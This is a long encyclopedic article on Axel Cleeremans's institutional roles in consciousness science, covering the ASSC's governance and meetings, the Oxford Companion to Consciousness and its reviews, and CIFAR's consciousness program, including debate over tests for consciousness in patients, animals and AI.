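# Axel Cleeremans's institutional roles in consciousness science: the ASSC, CIFAR and the Oxford Companion to Consciousness

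## Who is Axel Cleeremans, and what did he do in the ASSC?

Axel Cleeremans is a Belgian cognitive psychologist who works on learning and consciousness at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). He has also helped run the institutions of his field for more than twenty-five years. The main ones are the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), an academic society with a yearly conference; *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness* (2009), an encyclopedia he edited with Tim Bayne and Patrick Wilken; and a research programme on consciousness at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), of which he is a fellow. His work with the ASSC came first, and he has held more posts there than anywhere else in the field.

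According to his *Vita* (Cleeremans, 2019), he took his first degree at ULB in 1986 and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. His adviser was James McClelland, one of the psychologists who made artificial neural networks a standard tool for modelling the mind. His thesis was on implicit learning, which is picking up a regularity without being able to say what it is. For example, people who press buttons in response to flashing lights will speed up if the lights follow a hidden pattern, often without noticing the pattern. Cleeremans modelled this with networks that learn to predict the next event in a sequence from the present event and a trace of the earlier ones. He returned to Brussels in 1991 and has worked there since in posts funded by Belgium's National Fund for Scientific Research, from 2006 as a research director. His group at ULB now studies consciousness more broadly.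 His own theory, the radical plasticity thesis, holds that the brain learns to be conscious by learning about its own internal states.

### Why the field wanted a society

The word "conscious" has at least two meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, a phrase that Seth, He and Hohwy (2015), in *Editorial*, take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block, ASSC president in 2003, drew the distinction. The two usually occur together. For example, a person who sees a red light experiences red and can also say "red" and brake. But one may occur without the other. Block's example is someone who hears a drill in the street for some time before noticing it. On his reading, the person experienced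 the sound all along, but it became available for thought and report only when they noticed it. Others reject that reading, or the distinction itself. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued in the booklet of abstracts for the Oxford meeting, ASSC's *Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness 10th Gathering* (2006), that the distinction has only an ambiguous physical grounding.

The distinction complicates experiments. Laboratories mostly find out what people are conscious of by asking them or having them press a button, and both methods measure access. Whether they also measure experience is a philosophical question. Psychologists have to work out how to get trustworthy reports from participants, and neuroscientists have to find out what the brain is doing at that moment. Seth and colleagues describe the field's main strategy as connecting objective data about brain and behaviour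 with people's subjective data about their own experience, which can't be done well within a single university department.

Consciousness research also lacked respectability. Behaviourism pushed consciousness to the margins of psychology for much of the twentieth century, and according to Seth and colleagues, the cognitive science that followed mostly left it there. This changed around 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a neurobiology of consciousness and brain imaging began to show what happens in people's brains during different experiences. Some suspicion remained in 2005, when the neuroscientist Dehaene, then president of the ASSC, remarked in *Foreword* (Dehaene, 2005) that many scientists, who also tend to be the referees, still thought the field would do better to stick to technical terms such as "implicit" and "explicit".

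A society gives consciousness researchers conferences and journals where they don't have to justify studying the topic, but it can also isolate them. *Integrating consciousness science with cognitive neuroscience* describes the separate societies as one sign of a disconnect between the two fields. Another is that most editions of the standard handbook, *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, give consciousness a single chapter, often near the end.

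### How the ASSC works

The ASSC dates its founding to 1994. Cleeremans joined early, as an ordinary member in 1996, but was not a founder. Nor was he on the first executive board, formed that same year, which consisted of Bernard Baars, William Banks, Stanley Klein, Thomas Metzinger, David Chalmers and Patrick Wilken, according to the ASSC's *About Us* page.

The ASSC held its first conference in Claremont, California, in June 1997, under the title "What does implicit cognition tell us about consciousness?" Cleeremans had been working on more or less that question since his doctorate. Cleeremans and Jiménez (1997) presented a paper there.

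In 1999 the ASSC described itself as the publisher of two journals, *Consciousness and Cognition* and *Psyche*. Its website now lists *Psyche* as its official publication only for 2007 to 2010, and *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, an open-access journal from Oxford University Press, as its official journal since 2015.

Under the ASSC's *By-laws*, a board of nine is responsible for all decisions about the running and direction of the society. It consists of a president-elect, a president, a past president and six members-at-large. Two thirds of the board must approve a change to the by-laws or a payment of more than $5,000, and all other decisions need a simple majority. The board also creates and dissolves committees and appoints their members. An executive director handles the daily business.

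Members elect two members-at-large each year, for three-year terms, with a limit of two terms in a row. The board in effect picks the president, because it puts forward a single nominee for members to approve in the December elections. The nominee then spends three years on the board, first as president-elect, then as president and finally as past president. Only full voting members can vote or stand for election, and they need a graduate degree in a relevant discipline and, as a rule, at least two peer-reviewed articles on consciousness.

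### The Brussels meeting of 2000

Cleeremans joined the board in 1999 and straight afterwards took on his largest single job for the society, as main organiser of the fourth annual meeting. It was held at ULB from 29 June to 2 July 2000, and its theme was the unity of consciousness. One part of the brain deals mainly with colour and another with movement, yet a person sees one red ball rolling past; "binding" is the name for whatever joins the two. Wilken (1999), in *CFP*, circulated a call for papers, signed by Cleeremans, on how separate brain systems produce a single experience, when that unity breaks down, and whether experience is really unified.

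ASSC's *Scientific Program* (2000) lists twelve workshops, sixteen sessions of submitted talks, two poster sessions and sixteen plenary lectures, a large programme for a young society. Anne Treisman spoke on attention and binding, Francisco Varela on neural synchrony, Giulio Tononi on consciousness as both integrated and differentiated, and the philosophers Susan Hurley and Sydney Shoemaker on what the unity of consciousness is. Andrew Young spoke on overt and covert face recognition. Some patients with brain damage can't tell whose face they are looking at, but their bodily responses or reaction times show some recognition of it.

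Cleeremans shared responsibility for the meeting's academic content with the five other members of the programme committee, Chalmers, Koch, Philip Merikle, Antti Revonsuo and Wilken. He did the local work, receiving postal submissions at his laboratory and looking after the programme's web page, and he is the only chair named in the society's list of past meetings. The last morning's symposium, on implicit and explicit cognition, also seems to reflect his taste. Zoltan Dienes, Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter spoke, and Cleeremans, who had twice been a visitor at Perruchet's university in Dijon, was the discussant.

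Cleeremans was the sole editor of the publications that came out of the meeting. *Proceedings of the fourth Annual Meeting* (Cleeremans, 2000) filled a 102-page special issue of *Consciousness and Cognition*. *The unity of consciousness* (Cleeremans, 2003), a book from Oxford University Press, has chapters by neurophysiologists, psychologists and philosophers. The ideas in these volumes are the contributors' own, and Cleeremans's editing let people who had not attended the four-day meeting in Brussels read and cite them.

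### The board and the committees

He held his other posts jointly. The table compares the dates on the ASSC's *Past Leadership* and *About Us* pages with those in Cleeremans's CV and on his website.

| Office | Dates from the ASSC | Dates from Cleeremans |
|---|---|---|
| Board member, first period | 1999–2009 | 1999–2009 |
| Board member, second period | "2011–" in one entry, 2012–2018 in another | 2012–2018 |
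| Benefits and Publicity Committee | 2004–2005 | not listed |
| Student Committee | 2005–2008 | not listed |
| William James Prize Committee | 2008–2012, and again in 2026 | chair from 2009 |
| President | 2021 on one page, 2020 and 2021 on another | 2020–2021 in the CV, 2019–2021 on the website |

The same ASSC page gives both 2011 and 2012 as the start of his second period on the board. The later date is probably right, because it matches his CV and because 2012 to 2018 is exactly two three-year terms, the most that the by-laws allow in a row. The society votes in December, so an election win at the end of 2011 would explain the earlier date. His first period, from 1999 to 2009, is well over the present limit. Christof Koch was on the board for the same ten years, which suggests that the limit either came in later or wasn't applied at the time. In those years a small group that included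 Cleeremans stayed in charge for a long time.

Programme committees probably matter more to working researchers than the board does, because they decide who gets to speak. Besides Brussels, Cleeremans lists five committees, for the meetings in Barcelona, Memphis, Antwerp, Oxford and Berlin. (He dates Barcelona to 2001, but the society's list has 2002.) The 2006 Oxford committee guided the choice of keynotes, symposia, talks and tutorials, and had room for only three of the many symposia members proposed. Bayne and Wilken sat on it with him, three years before the three men's encyclopedia came out.

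Selection could be tight, as it was for the Berlin meeting. ASSC's *13th Annual Meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness* (2009) reports just over 300 proposals for 36 talks and 140 posters, so about one proposal in eight became a talk and about four in ten were rejected. Cleeremans was one of eight people on the committee that chose the programme. He also gave a talk criticising the theory that people make better complex decisions when they don't think about them consciously, and several of his current and former students and postdocs had posters. This was normal for the society, and Koch and Frédérique de Vignemont, who were also on the committee, gave talks too. In a field this small, the people who choose the programme are bound to be on it, and a seat on the committee is valuable.

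The student committee had the humbler job of getting students more involved in the society. While Cleeremans was on it, the committee held an evening for students at the Oxford meeting, offered a $250 prize for the best student presentation and set up the first mentoring scheme, which paired students with established researchers. By 2009 students made up more than 40% of attendees. These schemes were the committee's achievement more than his, since it always had several members. Some of them were students, including Cédric Laloyaux, then Cleeremans's doctoral student, who served in 2005–2006.

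Cleeremans has served on the committee for ASSC's William James Prize, which can help a young researcher's career. The prize rewards an outstanding published contribution by a researcher who is currently required to be within seven years of the doctorate. The winner receives $1,500, lifetime membership of ASSC and, more usefully, an invitation to give a plenary lecture at the annual conference, with travel paid. Stephen Fleming won in 2012, during Cleeremans's first spell on the committee, for work linking people's accuracy in judging their own performance to differences in brain structure. Fleming became the society's executive director two years later and is now on its board. Cleeremans describes himself as chair of the committee from 2009, with Tononi, Daniel Dennett and Chris Frith as members, but the society lists him as a member.

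### The presidency

The records disagree most about when Cleeremans was president of the ASSC. The ASSC's *Past Leadership* page lists no president for 2020, with a note that Covid postponed the election, and lists Cleeremans for 2021. Its *About Us* page lists him for both years and places the note about the election beside 2021. His CV gives 2020–2021 in one place and just 2020 in another, and his website gives 2019–2021.

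His CV from December 2019, before the pandemic, already lists him as elected president, so he can't have been elected in a vote that Covid delayed. Most likely he was president-elect in 2019, took over in 2020, and stayed for a second year because the vote on a successor was delayed. The 2019 on his website would be the year he was president-elect. This is a reconstruction, but it accounts for nearly all the dates, and Elisabeth Pacherie follows him in 2022 on both of the society's lists.

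The president has one of the board's nine votes, and the by-laws add little beyond the "usual duties" of the post. The post also provides a platform. Dennett gave a presidential address in Oxford in 2006, and Tononi used his hour in Berlin in 2009 to present his own theory of consciousness, integrated information theory. The title is a mark of esteem from colleagues on the board, confirmed by the members, but it gives the president no authority over the members' views, which differ widely.

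### Work outside the society

Cleeremans did similar work outside the ASSC. From 2007 to 2011 he chaired Action BM0605, a European network on consciousness with a total budget of about €500,000. The European programme COST set up the network to coordinate existing research through training schools, working groups, conferences and short visits between laboratories. Its stated aims included the emergence of a "consciousness" community in Europe. Cleeremans organised the network's first conference, in Ghent in November 2008. He was also president of the European Society for Cognitive Psychology from 2009, until 2010 according to his CV or 2011 according to his website.

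Cleeremans edited *Psychologica Belgica* from 2000 to 2005 and was an associate editor of *Consciousness and Cognition* from 2009 to 2017. In 2009 he also became field editor-in-chief of *Frontiers in Psychology*, an open-access journal that covers all of psychology.

### How the field stood in 2018

A survey from the last year of his second period on the board gives some idea of the community he was helping to run. For *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (2018), Michel, Fleming and colleagues asked 249 people 23 questions in January and February 2018. They counted 106 as experts, meaning people who had attended an ASSC conference or published more than five papers on consciousness.

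Most respondents (78%) thought the field was making progress, but about half thought it was harder to get an academic job in consciousness research than in other parts of neuroscience, and 36% thought the same of funding. 34% rated the work as less rigorous than that of other subfields and only 8% as more rigorous, and experts did not rate it more favourably than other respondents did. Compared with social neuroscience, 33% thought consciousness research was more rigorous and 10% thought it was less so, yet 41% thought its job market was worse and only 3% thought it was better. So a perceived lack of rigour can't fully explain why jobs seemed scarce.

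These numbers need some care because Michel and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook and Twitter. The sample was therefore not random, the response rate can't be calculated, and people who dislike the subject had little reason to take part. More than half of the respondents were based in Europe. The survey also came from within the field. Fleming was the ASSC's executive director at the time, and Cleeremans was field editor-in-chief of *Frontiers in Psychology*, which published it. The survey recorded what interested people believed about jobs and money in early 2018 and included no data on actual hiring or grants. Michel and colleagues defended their small sample by pointing out that an ASSC conference typically draws fewer than 500 people.

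## What is the Oxford Companion to Consciousness, and what did it do for the field?

Bayne, Cleeremans and Wilken's *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness* (2009) is a one-volume encyclopedia of consciousness research. Its entries run from "access consciousness" to "zombies", philosophers' imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. Oxford University Press published it on 4 June 2009, the day before the start of the ASSC's Berlin meeting, which Wilken co-chaired.

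### How the editors made it

The publisher says the book took five years, so work on it probably began around 2004. All three editors held ASSC posts in that period. According to ASSC records, Wilken sat on the board from 1997 to 2006 and was executive director from 2002 to 2006. Bayne served on the conference committee from 2004 to 2006 and then on the committee for the journal *Psyche*. Cleeremans was on the board throughout. His co-editors came from other disciplines. Bayne is a philosopher, and Wilken was a vision scientist who had moved into scientific publishing by the time the book appeared.

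The philosopher Gary Bartlett gives the fullest account of the book in his review, *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness*, for which he went through it entry by entry. He reports that the editors acknowledged a debt to Richard Gregory's *Oxford Companion to the Mind* and used an analysis of ten years of ASSC meeting reports to help choose their topics.

This was a sensible way to start, because meeting reports show what researchers were working on and so provide a check on the three editors' own interests. But it also meant that the society's conferences influenced what counted as the field. Subjects that came up year after year in ASSC talks had a stronger claim to an entry than those discussed mostly elsewhere.

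The method was also somewhat circular, because the editors had helped to shape the conferences. Cleeremans ran the Brussels meeting, Wilken co-chaired those of 1997, 2005 and 2006, and all three editors sat on the programme committee for Oxford in 2006. But the organisers wrote in the 2006 conference booklet, ASSC's *10th Gathering*, that members' own presentations made up the vast majority of the programme. So the list of topics reflected the interests of several hundred people, as filtered by committees.

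Many of the subjects and people in the same booklet reappear in the *Companion*. J. David Smith gave a keynote lecture on how humans and animals monitor their own uncertainty, and the *Companion* has an entry on animal metacognition. David Rosenthal taught a tutorial on higher-order theories of consciousness and wrote one of the longest entries in the book. Oxford University Press was a sponsor of the meeting. Other entries, such as those on wine and on the *Star Trek* character Spock, can hardly have come from conference reports.

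### What is in it

Bartlett counted 244 entries. The publisher advertises more than 250, perhaps because it includes cross-references such as "feedback, neural", which only points to "re-entrant processing". He classed 69 entries as mainly philosophical and about 18 others as partly philosophical, which leaves about 157, just under two thirds, that are plainly scientific.

Some of the scientific entries explain theories, such as global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Others cover phenomena such as déjà vu and automatic behaviour, or disorders such as agnosia, in which people can see an object but not recognise it. Many describe methods, from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, to signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing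 they are to say they did. Several entries cover animals, with separate ones for dolphins, great apes and ravens.

Bartlett estimates that the average entry has around 2,000 words, though some are more than twice as long and a few have fewer than 1,000. Most contributors wrote one entry, but Bayne wrote twelve, many of them short, on subjects such as the pineal gland and homunculi (the little people inside the head that bad theories of mind tend to assume).

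Ten topics have two entries each, one philosophical and one scientific: action, colour, dreaming, emotion, imagery, musical experience, orgasm, pain, the self and temporality. Orgasm features in a dispute over representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. Critics offer it as a counter-example because it has a very distinctive feel and doesn't obviously represent anything.

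The entries on imagery best show how pairing a scientific entry with a philosophical one could help readers. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether someone picturing a cat uses a mental representation laid out rather like a picture, or one more like a description, in which case the impression of an inner picture is misleading. Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of the pictorial account, wrote the scientific entry with two collaborators. Bartlett found that it defended Kosslyn's side throughout and never mentioned Zenon Pylyshyn, the leading critic. The philosophical entry was more balanced, which partly made up for this. Most topics had no second entry. Animal consciousness had no entry by a philosopher, although Bartlett would have welcomed one.

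### The editors' bet on science

In the preface, the editors wrote that a full understanding of consciousness will come, "if at all—only with the methods of science". This favours a field built around experiments, in which philosophers sharpen the questions and criticise the answers but can't fully explain consciousness on their own. The proportions of the book fit that view, and so does Cleeremans's career, though all three editors made the statement, one of them a philosopher.

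With "if at all", the editors concede that nobody may ever fully understand consciousness. Their "only" is more contentious. Even if neuroscientists knew exactly which brain activity goes with the experience of red, someone could still ask why that activity comes with any experience, and it isn't obvious what further experiment would answer the question. The editors could reply that philosophers have long debated such questions without settling them, and that science solved older puzzles about life and matter. That is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't prove that science will solve this one too.

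The ASSC did not impose the editors' view on its meetings. Its Berlin meeting, which opened the day after publication, included keynote lectures by two philosophers, Jaegwon Kim on what armchair reflection can contribute and David Papineau on the explanatory gap between brain and experience. Uriah Kriegel also taught a workshop there on the philosophy of consciousness. He later edited *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Consciousness*, which started from nearly the opposite worry to the editors'. According to Daily Philosophy's review, Kriegel was concerned that science can't answer all the relevant questions, so a full understanding also needs philosophy.

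### What the reviewer liked and disliked

Bartlett called the *Companion* the most comprehensive book of its kind and thought every consciousness researcher and university library should own it. He particularly liked the entries that crossed disciplines. For instance, the philosopher William Hirstein combined conceptual analysis with clinical findings in the entry on confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of what they did or why.

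Bartlett's most practical complaint was that the book has no index. A reader who wants to find everything it says about Daniel Dennett has to guess which entries might mention him and search them one by one. Entries can also be awkward to find. Smell is under "olfaction", with no pointer from "smell", and neural feedback is under F while cognitive feelings are under C. Bartlett also noticed small misprints every few pages and a missing figure in the entry on iconic memory, which he thought forgivable in a book of at least 600,000 words.

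The publisher promises entries accessible to the general reader, but Bartlett found most of them dense and often technical. Some barely mention consciousness, leaving readers to work out the connection. He recommended the book to graduate students and professional researchers, but not to people new to cognitive science. Bartlett is more believable because he gives examples, and the publisher had a commercial interest in promoting the book.

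The slanted surveys are a more serious fault than the missing index. Dennett's entry explains his own method for studying consciousness, which is fine because the entry is named after that method. But Rosenthal's entry is titled "philosophy and the study of consciousness", and he organised it as a defence of his own higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. Beginners are the least able to spot this, because they don't yet know which rival views are missing. Rosenthal was also the ASSC's president in 2008. In a small field, the people who know a subject best are often parties to its disputes, so editors who want experts can't easily avoid them. But editors can ask them to present the other side, and it seems that either nobody asked Kosslyn to do this or he ignored the request.

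### The two rivals from 2007

Two other large surveys had come out two years earlier: *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness*, edited by Max Velmans and Susan Schneider, and *The Cambridge Handbook of Consciousness*, edited by Philip Zelazo, Morris Moscovitch and Evan Thompson. Both consist of long review essays. The Blackwell volume had 55 newly commissioned chapters, according to a notice of the book by the ASSC's first president (Baars, 2007).

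A long essay gives an author room to describe experiments in detail, follow an argument through its objections and explain how the parts of a subject fit together, so someone new to a central topic was probably better off with one of the 2007 books. The *Companion* had over four times as many entries as the Blackwell volume had chapters, so it could cover side topics that would never get a full chapter, and a reader could look up an unfamiliar term in a few minutes. It therefore complemented the earlier books more than it replaced them. The lack of an index is especially odd in an encyclopedia, which people use to look things up.

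### What it had on machines

The *Companion* has at least two entries on artificial minds. One of them, Ron Chrisley's *Artificial intelligence and the study of consciousness* (2009, pp. 62–66), defines AI broadly, as any attempt to create artefacts that have mental properties or that show characteristic aspects of systems with such properties. These properties include perception, emotion and consciousness, as well as intelligence. On this definition, AI includes trying to build a conscious machine, and also building a machine that only models some aspect of consciousness, as a wind tunnel models flight without flying.

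The other entry is *Machine consciousness* by Owen Holland, a roboticist who had edited a collection of papers on the subject in 2003. The University of Sussex lists his entry without its text, but he gave his view in a competing encyclopedia the same year. In *Artificial intelligence and consciousness*, Holland and Gamez (2009) concluded that none of the objections to machine consciousness is conclusive, and that many theories openly allow for phenomenal consciousness in artificial systems. This is a claim about possibility, and it doesn't imply that any machine of 2009 was conscious or that anyone knew how to build one that would be.

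Much of the work in this area had more modest aims. Gamez (2008), Holland's former doctoral student, divided it into four kinds: reproducing the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness, reproducing the mental abilities, reproducing the internal architecture, and trying to make a machine that really has experiences. Success at the first three doesn't guarantee the fourth. For example, people can drive home with their minds on something else, so a car's ability to drive itself home is weak evidence that it has experiences.

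*I think, therefore…* (Evans-Pughe, 2009) describes Holland's own attempt to build a conscious robot, which began with a grant of about £500,000. The project was based on an idea from Thomas Metzinger, Antonio Damasio and others that a conscious agent must have models of itself and its surroundings, and that the two models must be able to affect each other. Holland's team thought the robot's self-model should resemble a human's, so they gave the robot a human-like body with artificial bones, muscles and tendons. They called it CRONOS and linked it to a detailed computer simulation of itself, SIMNOS. They hoped SIMNOS would begin to "imagine" actions on its own and then carry them out with the real body.

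The project officially ended in 2007 without a conscious robot. The team had spent most of its time building the equipment, and was only ready to let the system run on its own a year later. Gamez did build a network of simulated neurons to control SIMNOS's eye movements, and examined which parts of it would be conscious according to theories by Giulio Tononi, Igor Aleksander and Metzinger. Even with full access to the network, he got a different answer from each theory. He couldn't say how much consciousness the theories predicted, because nobody had calibrated the measures on waking people.

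Evans-Pughe also interviewed Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist who had chaired the ASSC's Oxford meeting with Wilken. Rees pointed out that nobody thinks there is weather inside a computer that simulates the weather, and asked why a computer running a model of consciousness should be conscious. He did not rule it out. His question challenges computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. A functionalist would answer that simulating some things does produce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. CRONOS couldn't settle this disagreement over whether consciousness is more like weather or addition.

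Chrisley had already taught a tutorial on machine models of consciousness, including Holland's robots, with Aleksander and Murray Shanahan at the 2006 ASSC meeting. By commissioning these entries, Cleeremans and his co-editors treated machine consciousness as a legitimate part of the field years before chatbots made it a public question, though this did not mean they endorsed Holland's answer.

### Did it influence anyone?

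There is some evidence that librarians valued the *Companion*. The Book Checkout, a distributor's catalogue, lists it as "Choice OAT", which seems to mean that *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named it an Outstanding Academic Title. At least one university library recommends it in a guide to psychology reference works. The publisher reissued it in print in 2014 and also issued it online, where text search should partly make up for the missing index.

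None of this shows that the book changed anyone's research. Good citation figures are hard to find, partly because scholars may cite a single entry under its author's name, as with Holland's or Chrisley's, and often consult an encyclopedia without citing it. Bartlett's recommendation is good evidence of the book's quality when it came out, but he couldn't know how many people would use it. *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness*, meanwhile, went into a revised second edition, which Akademika lists.

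## What is CIFAR's consciousness program, and what is his part in it?

CIFAR brings together researchers from different countries and disciplines to work on a shared question for years at a time. Its Brain, Mind & Consciousness program began in 2014, and Cleeremans joined it as a senior fellow in 2015. CIFAR still listed him as a fellow in July 2026. The program has had at least five directors (Adrian Owen, Melvyn Goodale, Anil Seth, Tim Bayne and Liad Mudrik), and Cleeremans does not appear to have been one of them.

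### How a CIFAR program works

A program's co-directors and advisors invite its fellows, according to CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* page. Fellows keep their university jobs and meet regularly as a group. In July 2026 CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness* page listed twelve fellows and three co-directors. These fifteen people worked in nine countries, with only two in Canada.

Younger researchers can apply to be Global Scholars. Driedger (2025), in *Applications Open*, describes the scheme as a chance to lead risky interdisciplinary research, meet more people and get leadership training in the first years of running a laboratory. Fourteen scholars have belonged to the consciousness program since 2016, and one of them, Megan Peters, is now a fellow. The program also runs a four-day winter school for postdocs and senior graduate students, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

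Each program also has a committee of senior advisors. Goodale, who co-founded the consciousness program, chairs its committee, so the advice doesn't come entirely from outside. The periodic reviews are more independent. Do (2026) explains in *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* that independent expert panels and CIFAR's Research Council assess a program before the board of directors decides whether to renew it. CIFAR renewed three programs and closed one in 2020, and in 2026 it renewed six and decided to close its decarbonisation program. The consciousness program continued after both rounds.

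A CIFAR fellowship provides a title, regular contact with a chosen group of peers and a good way to find co-authors, but not a university post or full research funding. CIFAR (2025) reported that its researchers had raised $288 million in one year from other sources to expand projects that began in its programs.

### From human consciousness to animals and machines

In April 2013 CIFAR asked researchers around the world to propose new programs. It received 260 letters of intent and chose four proposals, including one from Owen and Goodale, according to their employer, Western University (2014). Owen and Goodale wanted to find the biological basis of the human consciousness "that sets us apart from other species". CIFAR gave them six to eighteen months to recruit, so Cleeremans, who joined in 2015, was probably one of the first fellows. In an early description of the program, Brain Canada,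 a funder, counted 22 researchers from 18 institutions.

In March 2020, CIFAR renewed the program and made Seth a co-director. Rutka (2020), in *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness*, reported that Seth planned to connect the program with other CIFAR programs. Owen was still one of two co-directors in June 2024. By July 2026 he was an ordinary fellow, and the co-directors were Bayne, Mudrik and Seth.

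The program's stated aims have changed more than its membership. The founders asked what makes human consciousness special, and CIFAR's program page still opened with that idea in July 2026. The description CIFAR published with the March 2026 renewal is much broader. It covers consciousness in "humans, nonhuman animals and synthetic biological systems", and adds artificial intelligence and developmental psychology to neuroscience and philosophy as perspectives. The program's goals are to develop "clinical and computational markers" for detecting consciousness, find out what conscious experience evolved to do, and describe how much it varies between people.

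CIFAR names AI as one of the perspectives that the program brings to consciousness, but doesn't list AI systems among the things it studies. It had already listed computer science, "including artificial intelligence", among the disciplines on the program page. "Synthetic biological systems" most naturally means things like neural organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. A computational marker might also work on a chatbot, but CIFAR doesn't promise one in the announcement.

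### The 2024 paper on tests for consciousness

The program's members were working on how to detect consciousness well before the new description. In May 2024 thirteen of them, including Bayne, Seth and Cleeremans, published a review, *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They examined how anyone could find out whether a patient, baby, animal or machine has phenomenal consciousness. They aimed to work out what would make a test trustworthy, and reported no new experiment.

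The best-known example is the command-following test, which Owen and others introduced in 2006 for unresponsive patients. Researchers ask the patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and record their brain activity. The patient passes if this activity resembles that of healthy people doing the same. Another test uses the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, because conscious people tend to have more complex responses.

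Bayne and colleagues classify tests along four dimensions:

- Target population is the kind of system the test is for.
- Specificity is how rarely the test passes something that isn't conscious.
- Sensitivity is how rarely it fails something that is conscious.
- Rational confidence is how much reason there is to trust the estimates of specificity and sensitivity.

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the population, so a test that works on healthy adults may fail elsewhere. A conscious patient might fail the command-following test because they can't hear or understand the instruction, and a baby or an octopus would fail for similar reasons. An AI system, on the other hand, could follow commands perfectly without being conscious.

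Passing a test for consciousness multiplies the odds that something is conscious by the share of conscious cases that would pass, divided by the share of unconscious cases that would. In an invented example where 60% of conscious patients and 2% of unconscious ones would pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 30. A failure multiplies them by only about 0.4, so many of the patients who fail may still be conscious. If 99% of chatbots would pass whether or not they were conscious, a pass would leave the odds unchanged and provide no evidence of consciousness.

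Nobody knows the right numbers, because nobody has an independent way to check who is conscious. Bayne and colleagues consider three ways around this. One is to argue that a new test is a variant of an accepted one. Doctors already treat a patient who squeezes a hand on request as conscious, so perhaps they should treat a patient who imagines playing tennis on request the same way. This is reasonable for patients but doesn't help with machines, because command following isn't good evidence that a machine is conscious.

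Another way is to derive tests from a theory of consciousness. But there are at least 22 serious theories, most of them about human adults, and researchers would need to know which things are conscious in order to tell which theory is right.

The authors prefer a third approach, the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a group whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. If conscious beings share one too, researchers can start with rough signs of consciousness and improve them. The authors compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by whether the readings matched obvious facts, such as boiling water being hotter than ice. Later they trusted thermometers enough to use them to correct their own sense of hot and cold.

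The strategy has several steps:

1. Researchers try a set of tests on healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and keep the tests that agree with each other.
2. They apply those tests to a neighbouring population, such as unresponsive patients or infants, along with any new tests that suit it.
3. They look at which tests still agree, and raise or lower their confidence in each. This can also change how far they trust a test in healthy adults.
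4. They take the revised set to a population further away, and repeat.

Tests for consciousness will sometimes give conflicting results. A patient might imagine tennis on request but show no sign of following the story of a film. One of the tests must be wrong about whether the patient is conscious, and researchers have to judge which error is more likely, given how the two tests have performed in similar people.

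Bayne and colleagues say little about AI and don't judge whether any existing system is conscious. They place AI systems, organoids and xenobots (tiny artificial organisms made of animal cells) clearly further from healthy adults than babies, patients or our close animal relatives are. They want human cases to keep a certain priority, but they don't insist on finishing the work on humans and animals before anyone tests a machine. The only AI-specific test they discuss, by the philosopher Susan Schneider, checks whether an isolated system comes up with ideas about inner experience on its own. Most chatbots are poor candidates for it because they were trained on a great deal of human writing about inner experience.

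### Objections and later work

The authors themselves raised a serious objection. Consciousness might have a different underlying nature in different kinds of system, in which case a search that starts with humans would find only human-like consciousness. They replied that any search has to start with cases people agree on, and that there is no evidence yet of more than one kind of consciousness. This is a fair defence of starting with humans, but the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring when nobody has a trusted way to look for other kinds.

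In the first published criticism, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch liked the general strategy but wanted its first phase to include a wide range of animals, because researchers can run many different tests on many species. They complained that the review left out nearly all the tests that animal researchers use. They also asked why its chart treated the magnetic-pulse test as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds.

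All thirteen authors replied in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024). They agreed that animals matter, and said the chart was never meant to show how far each population is from healthy adults. But the chart's caption says it divides populations into levels by a provisional order of validation, so the critics' reading was understandable. The authors conceded that the chart's entries were contestable, but didn't explain why so many animal tests were missing. Their stronger point was that the critics also rank populations, since the critics wouldn't give data on AI the same weight as data on animals.

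In 2025, Mudrik filled part of the gap with *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, written with Negro. It lists thirteen tests, up from seven in the 2024 review, and four of them are designed for animals, up from one. In one of the added tests, an animal has to decide whether to put up with an unpleasantly hot dispenser to get food. Negro and Mudrik describe all such tests as ways to raise or lower the probability that a subject is conscious. They note that the magnetic-pulse test is very good at predicting which patients will recover consciousness, so people can trust it without accepting the theory that inspired it. No similar evidence supports the AI tests, and Negro and Mudrik call Schneider's test hypothetical.

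The 2024 review also left open how to measure the distance between populations. Depending on the measure, a newborn baby is either closer to a healthy adult than an octopus is or further away. Peters addressed this question in *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* (2026), which proposes a statistical model that uses explicit judgements of how systems resemble and differ from each other. The model is meant to separate a population's actual characteristics from the distortion caused by using a test on a population very different from the one it was developed on.

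Florentin Koch (not the Christof Koch who sat on the ASSC board) doubts that progress with animals would settle much about machines. In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) points out that even a test that worked on every patient, baby and animal would have been validated only in living things. Applying it to a computer requires a further assumption, that the sign it measures still accompanies experience when the material and organisation are very different. He suggests trying tests on intermediate systems, such as living neurons connected to a simulated world. If a test gave inconsistent results there, researchers would have less reason to trust it on AI. Consistent results would be encouraging, but wouldn't prove that the test detects consciousness. Koch's argument seems right, and it makes the last step of the 2024 strategy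 look much harder than the earlier ones.

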